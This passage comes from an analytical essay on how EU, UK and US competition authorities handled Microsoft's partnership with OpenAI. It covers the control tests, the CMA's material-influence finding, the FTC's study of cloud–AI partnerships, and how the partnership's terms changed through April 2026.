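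The earlier policy helps explain why the Commission's decision on OpenAI depended on control. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was far too small to meet the ordinary thresholds, but in the first half of 2024 the Commission still believed that member states could refer a deal regardless of turnover. Its finding that there was no concentration ruled out a referral as well.

Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal, and the judgment immediately led all of them to withdraw their requests. The Commission took note of the withdrawals on 18 September, a day before its deadline to decide on the requests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission notes withdrawal of Member States’ referral requests* (2024). It therefore did not review the Inflection deal, which it considered a concentration, although it had examined Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI and found no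 concentration.

Vestager described several remaining routes to review. A member state can still refer a deal if it has jurisdiction under its own law or if, like Luxembourg, it has no merger control. Some countries base jurisdiction on a deal's price or on market shares instead of turnover, and others have "call-in" powers, which let an authority demand to review a deal that falls below the usual thresholds. National authorities can also examine a completed merger under the antitrust rules, following the separate *Towercast* judgment. Vestager preferred review in advance because it is quicker and gives companies more certainty.

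The Commission's revision of its merger guidelines does not appear to change any of this. The Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*, published on 30 April 2026, presents the draft as a replacement for the two existing sets of guidelines on how mergers affect competition. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) notes that the draft is organised around the ways a merger can do harm. The draft would not replace the Regulation or the 2008 Notice, which contain the test for control.

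The Commission's draft revised merger guidelines pay more attention to minority stakes. Mondaq's *The draft revised EU merger guidelines* describes a framework for shareholdings that do not give control, and A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* lists minority shareholdings and access to commercially sensitive information among the concerns covered. These concerns would matter only once the Commission had a merger to assess, and Microsoft's interest in OpenAI would still not count as one by itself. If Microsoft bought another AI developer, for example, officials might consider that interest when judging the harm from the purchase.

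A pending court case will test how far national call-in powers can bring deals below the EU's merger thresholds under Commission review. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, bought the Israeli start-up Run:ai in 2024 for $700 million, according to Verdict. The deal fell below both the EU's and Italy's thresholds, but the Italian authority called it in and referred it to Brussels. Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes this as the first Article 22 referral the Commission had accepted since the *Illumina/GRAIL* judgment. The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024, and Nvidia sued the following month to challenge the decision to review it.

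The Commission can distinguish this case from *Illumina/GRAIL* because Italy had the power to review the deal under its own law. Nvidia's argument rests on the Court's concern for legal certainty. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Nvidia/Run:AI referral* points out that a company cannot know "quickly and easily" whether an authority will call in a deal below the thresholds. If the General Court, the EU's lower court, accepts that objection, a formal national power may not be enough to justify the referral.

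The General Court heard the case in March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026) and is due to rule on 16 December. A victory for Nvidia could prevent the Commission from using the same route again, though it would not undo the purchase of Run:ai. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) gives a current example of a deal this could affect, Nvidia's agreement to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models whose annual revenue of about $150 million is too low for an ordinary EU review.

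## The British and American inquiries, and the partnership since

The Commission never published its reasons, but the CMA issued a 23-page decision on a closely related question. According to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), it invited comments on 8 December 2023, formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day. The formal inquiry was so short because the CMA had already spent fifteen months questioning both companies and reading their internal documents. The CMA usually gathers its evidence before a formal launch, because the launch starts a statutory period of 40 working days.

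### Why the case turned on de facto control

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can materially influence a company's policy, de facto control if it can determine that policy without a legal majority, and full legal control if it holds a controlling interest. "Policy" means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction. An investor that can veto some of a company's plans may therefore have material influence, but it has de facto control only if it can decide those plans. The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control.

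A move from one level of control to the next can create a relevant merger situation, which is required for a review. The CMA needed such a move because it believed Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and it was too late to review that step. The law generally allows a review only within four months of a deal's completion or of its main facts becoming known.

The CMA had twice decided not to investigate. In 2019 it saw no reason to, since the AI sector was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about the new agreements. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because Microsoft had probably held its influence since 2019 and the agreements had not changed that. As in Germany, Microsoft gained its influence before OpenAI had much of a business for a merger authority to examine.

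Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had material influence over OpenAI. This did little to weaken its position, because the CMA could not review influence dating from 2019 and had to prove de facto control, which was harder.

OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it. It told the CMA in December 2023 that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, and it still denied Microsoft's influence in May 2024. In September 2024, however, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers. The CMA redacted the names of all five inputs, OpenAI's description of the hold and many of the details.

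OpenAI may have had tactical reasons for the change. By then the two companies were renegotiating their computing arrangements, and OpenAI was planning a corporate restructuring that affected Microsoft's interest. A complaint to a regulator could have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position. But the CMA did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone, because it found supporting evidence in internal documents from both companies.

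### Three sources of influence

The CMA looked first at investment and governance. In October 2024, Microsoft had added an undisclosed sum to its earlier $13 billion investment. The CMA found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The published text does not reveal what Microsoft wanted.

OpenAI also told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights as leverage over the planned restructuring. The CMA considered this right a typical protection for a financial investor, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence. A right that gives an investor no formal control can still be valuable in a negotiation if the company badly needs the investor's consent.

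On the other hand, Microsoft had few formal rights and had given up its observer seat, and OpenAI's board had grown to ten members by January 2025. OpenAI had also found other sources of money. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit facility from a group of banks.

Microsoft could put more direct pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing. OpenAI's computing needs were growing rapidly, and for years it could buy only from Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, but it redacted its description of that conduct. It concluded that Microsoft could still use computing to exert a high degree of influence even after the exclusivity loosened in January 2025.

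The third source was Microsoft's exclusive licence and its rights over what OpenAI could do commercially. The CMA gave three examples, all partly redacted:

- In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's models instead.
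- In the same period, Apple approached OpenAI about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft "seems to have been content" for OpenAI to make a deal.
- In the second half of 2024, OpenAI decided not to pursue something that the CMA does not identify.

The Apple example also bears on the Commission's finding. If OpenAI made its June 2024 deal with Apple only after Microsoft had raised no objection, the deal is weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence than it looked from the outside.

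Other evidence suggests that OpenAI acts independently. Microsoft told the CMA that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, aimed at Microsoft's business customers, and had later connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, a rival of Microsoft's OneDrive. The CMA accepted that OpenAI had pursued commercial strategies and developed its models independently. It concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but not the power to determine its policy.

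### The January 2025 change

On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft (2025) announced that it was giving up its exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity. It would instead have a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft had also "approved" OpenAI building additional capacity, primarily for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Stargate planned to spend $100 billion initially.

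Microsoft kept its exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI also made a large new commitment to buy from Azure. The CMA noted "important limitations" on the new freedom and redacted most of them.

The change nevertheless strongly influenced the result. The CMA reached its conclusion "particularly in light of recent developments" that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing, and it limited the finding to the partnership "in its current form". It did not say whether Microsoft had held de facto control before January.

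There are reasons to doubt that it would have found such control. Several of its examples of independence date from 2023 and 2024, and influence over particular projects is much less than the power to determine a company's policy. But the wording suggests that the case was close, and the new computing terms probably made the finding easier to reach.

Microsoft had a clear interest in making the change while the CMA was investigating. On 13 January, eight days before the announcement, it argued to the CMA that it was no longer OpenAI's exclusive supplier "in practice". OpenAI also wanted more computing power, which was an ordinary commercial reason for the change, and the companies had described their plans to the CMA in October 2024.

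### Comparison with the Commission's finding

The Commission found no lasting control in June 2024, seven months before Microsoft loosened its exclusivity. OpenAI had not yet raised its $6.6 billion or given the CMA its more critical account of Microsoft. So the Commission reached its finding even though OpenAI depended more on Microsoft then than it did when the CMA made its decision.

The CMA's and the Commission's findings can be consistent because the tests differ. De facto control in the UK requires the power to determine policy, whereas under EU law the power to block strategic decisions can be enough for decisive influence. The EU test is easier to meet in this respect, so the CMA's conclusion does not automatically support the Commission's.

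Microsoft's consent rights might have mattered more to the European Commission than to the CMA if they covered enough of OpenAI's strategy. The CMA's examples concern only particular collaborations, and the redactions make it impossible to tell how broad the rights were.

The CMA's evidence makes the Commission's finding look less secure than it did on the facts public in June 2024. If the Commission read similar documents, it presumably had reasons to reach its finding despite them, but if it relied mainly on the contracts and the companies' statements, it may have missed how Microsoft used its position, especially as OpenAI was denying any material influence until at least May 2024.

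### The charge of political pressure

Some critics attributed the CMA's decision to politics. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. Foxglove, a British campaign group, complained that the CMA had left the case undecided for more than a year and then found no problem within weeks of Gurr's arrival. The group saw this as a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the government to weaken the regulator.

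The CMA replied that it had ruled only on jurisdiction. Its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". It had worried, for instance, that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models in cloud computing and office software, but without a relevant merger situation it did not have to decide whether that was likely.

This corrects the impression that the CMA had approved the partnership, but it does not explain why the CMA found that it had no jurisdiction. The timing does little to explain it either, because the new chair and the new computing terms arrived in the same week. An authority anxious to please Microsoft would probably not have stressed Microsoft's influence so often. But the test has no clear threshold, so it leaves room for judgement, and pressure could affect that judgement without leaving evidence. No public evidence shows that ministers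 intervened in the case.

The CMA has since opened an investigation of Microsoft under separate powers that do not require a merger. It is considering whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", a designation that would let the CMA set rules for how the company behaves. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) covers the investigation.

### The FTC's study and investigation

The American FTC began with a study of AI partnerships. In January 2024 it sent orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions even without a particular enforcement case in mind. The orders went to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, and covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

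The staff report, the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out in January 2025. It describes four features that bear on Microsoft's influence:

- **Equity and revenue:** The cloud companies received significant equity and certain rights to share revenue. The agreements also left open the possibility that they might one day buy the developers outright.
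- **Consultation and control:** The cloud companies obtained consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees, in some cases including board seats.
- **Cloud spending:** The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services.
- **Information:** The cloud companies gained access to intellectual property and to financial and performance data, which they might use to develop competing products.

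The staff called the third feature "circular spending". It reduces the investor's risk because much of the money comes back as revenue. It also ties the developer to one supplier, and the staff warned that such commitments, along with technical barriers, could make switching harder.

The report is less useful than the CMA's decision for judging Microsoft's control of OpenAI. The staff combined or anonymised the companies' confidential information, and not every term applied to every partnership, so readers often cannot tell which findings concern Microsoft. The staff also said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

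The FTC's two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but objected to the section on possible future harm. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to weaken competition from them.

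Ferguson became chair of the FTC days later and inherited a separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft. Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024) had reported in November that the investigation covered cloud computing and software licensing, among other things. Fortune (2025) reported in March that FTC staff were still working on it and meeting other companies.

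OpenAI is one part of this investigation. About a third of the questions that the FTC sent Microsoft in late 2024 concerned AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). These questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, removing a potential competitor. The ten organisations that wrote to the European Commission in January 2024 had raised a similar concern.

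By February 2026 the FTC had sent legally binding demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's rivals. They focused on whether Microsoft makes its software harder to use on other clouds, and whether it bundles AI and security products with Windows and Office. Feiner (2026), in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, wrote that the FTC would not necessarily sue. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that agencies tend to gather such information in the earlier stages. The two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, could drop the matter quietly. Microsoft said it was cooperating and that its practices promote competition.

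### The partnership after March 2025

When the CMA ruled, it did not know what stake or rights Microsoft would have after OpenAI's restructuring. The companies settled this on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI's for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares and must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI Nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

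Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% in the new company at about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. OpenAI published a matching statement. The two companies revised the terms again in April 2026.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | Microsoft has a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
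| OpenAI's API | Azure only | Azure only, with an exception for US national security customers | Any cloud, though products ship first on Azure unless it cannot support them |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2030 | To 2032, exclusive until artificial general intelligence | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | Continues until an expert panel verifies artificial general intelligence | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a cap |

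The October agreement strengthened Microsoft's position in some ways. Microsoft exchanged its capped profit rights for shares, and its licence was extended to models developed after OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI could also no longer decide alone that it had reached that point, because an independent panel would have to verify the claim. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft appeared "at first glance" to have won significant concessions.

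The agreement secured Microsoft's financial interest but reduced its say over OpenAI's choices. The OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the new company's directors, so Microsoft did not gain control of the board. Microsoft also lost some leverage because, having agreed to the restructuring, it could no longer bargain over its consent. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft became free to pursue artificial general intelligence alone or with other partners.

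The remaining exclusivity lasted six more months. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, Microsoft published a joint statement saying that its licence was still exclusive. Azure also remained the only host for "stateless" API calls, in which the model keeps no memory from one request to the next.

On 27 April the companies dropped both restrictions. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced in identical wording that OpenAI could now serve all its products on any cloud. In return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold.

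The April amendment reduced Microsoft's influence by ending the API exclusivity, which the CMA had said still limited OpenAI's freedom after January 2025. Microsoft still gets most new products first, which gives it a commercial advantage but no means of stopping OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals.

The two companies are more closely tied financially than ever. Prior (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of OpenAI's revenue. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) put the figure for one quarter at $10 billion, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

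Those payments give Microsoft a stronger reason to care what OpenAI does, but they also mean Microsoft would lose more in a serious dispute. Even if all of the $10 billion a quarter went on cloud services, OpenAI would need more than six years to spend the additional $250 billion it promised to spend on Azure.
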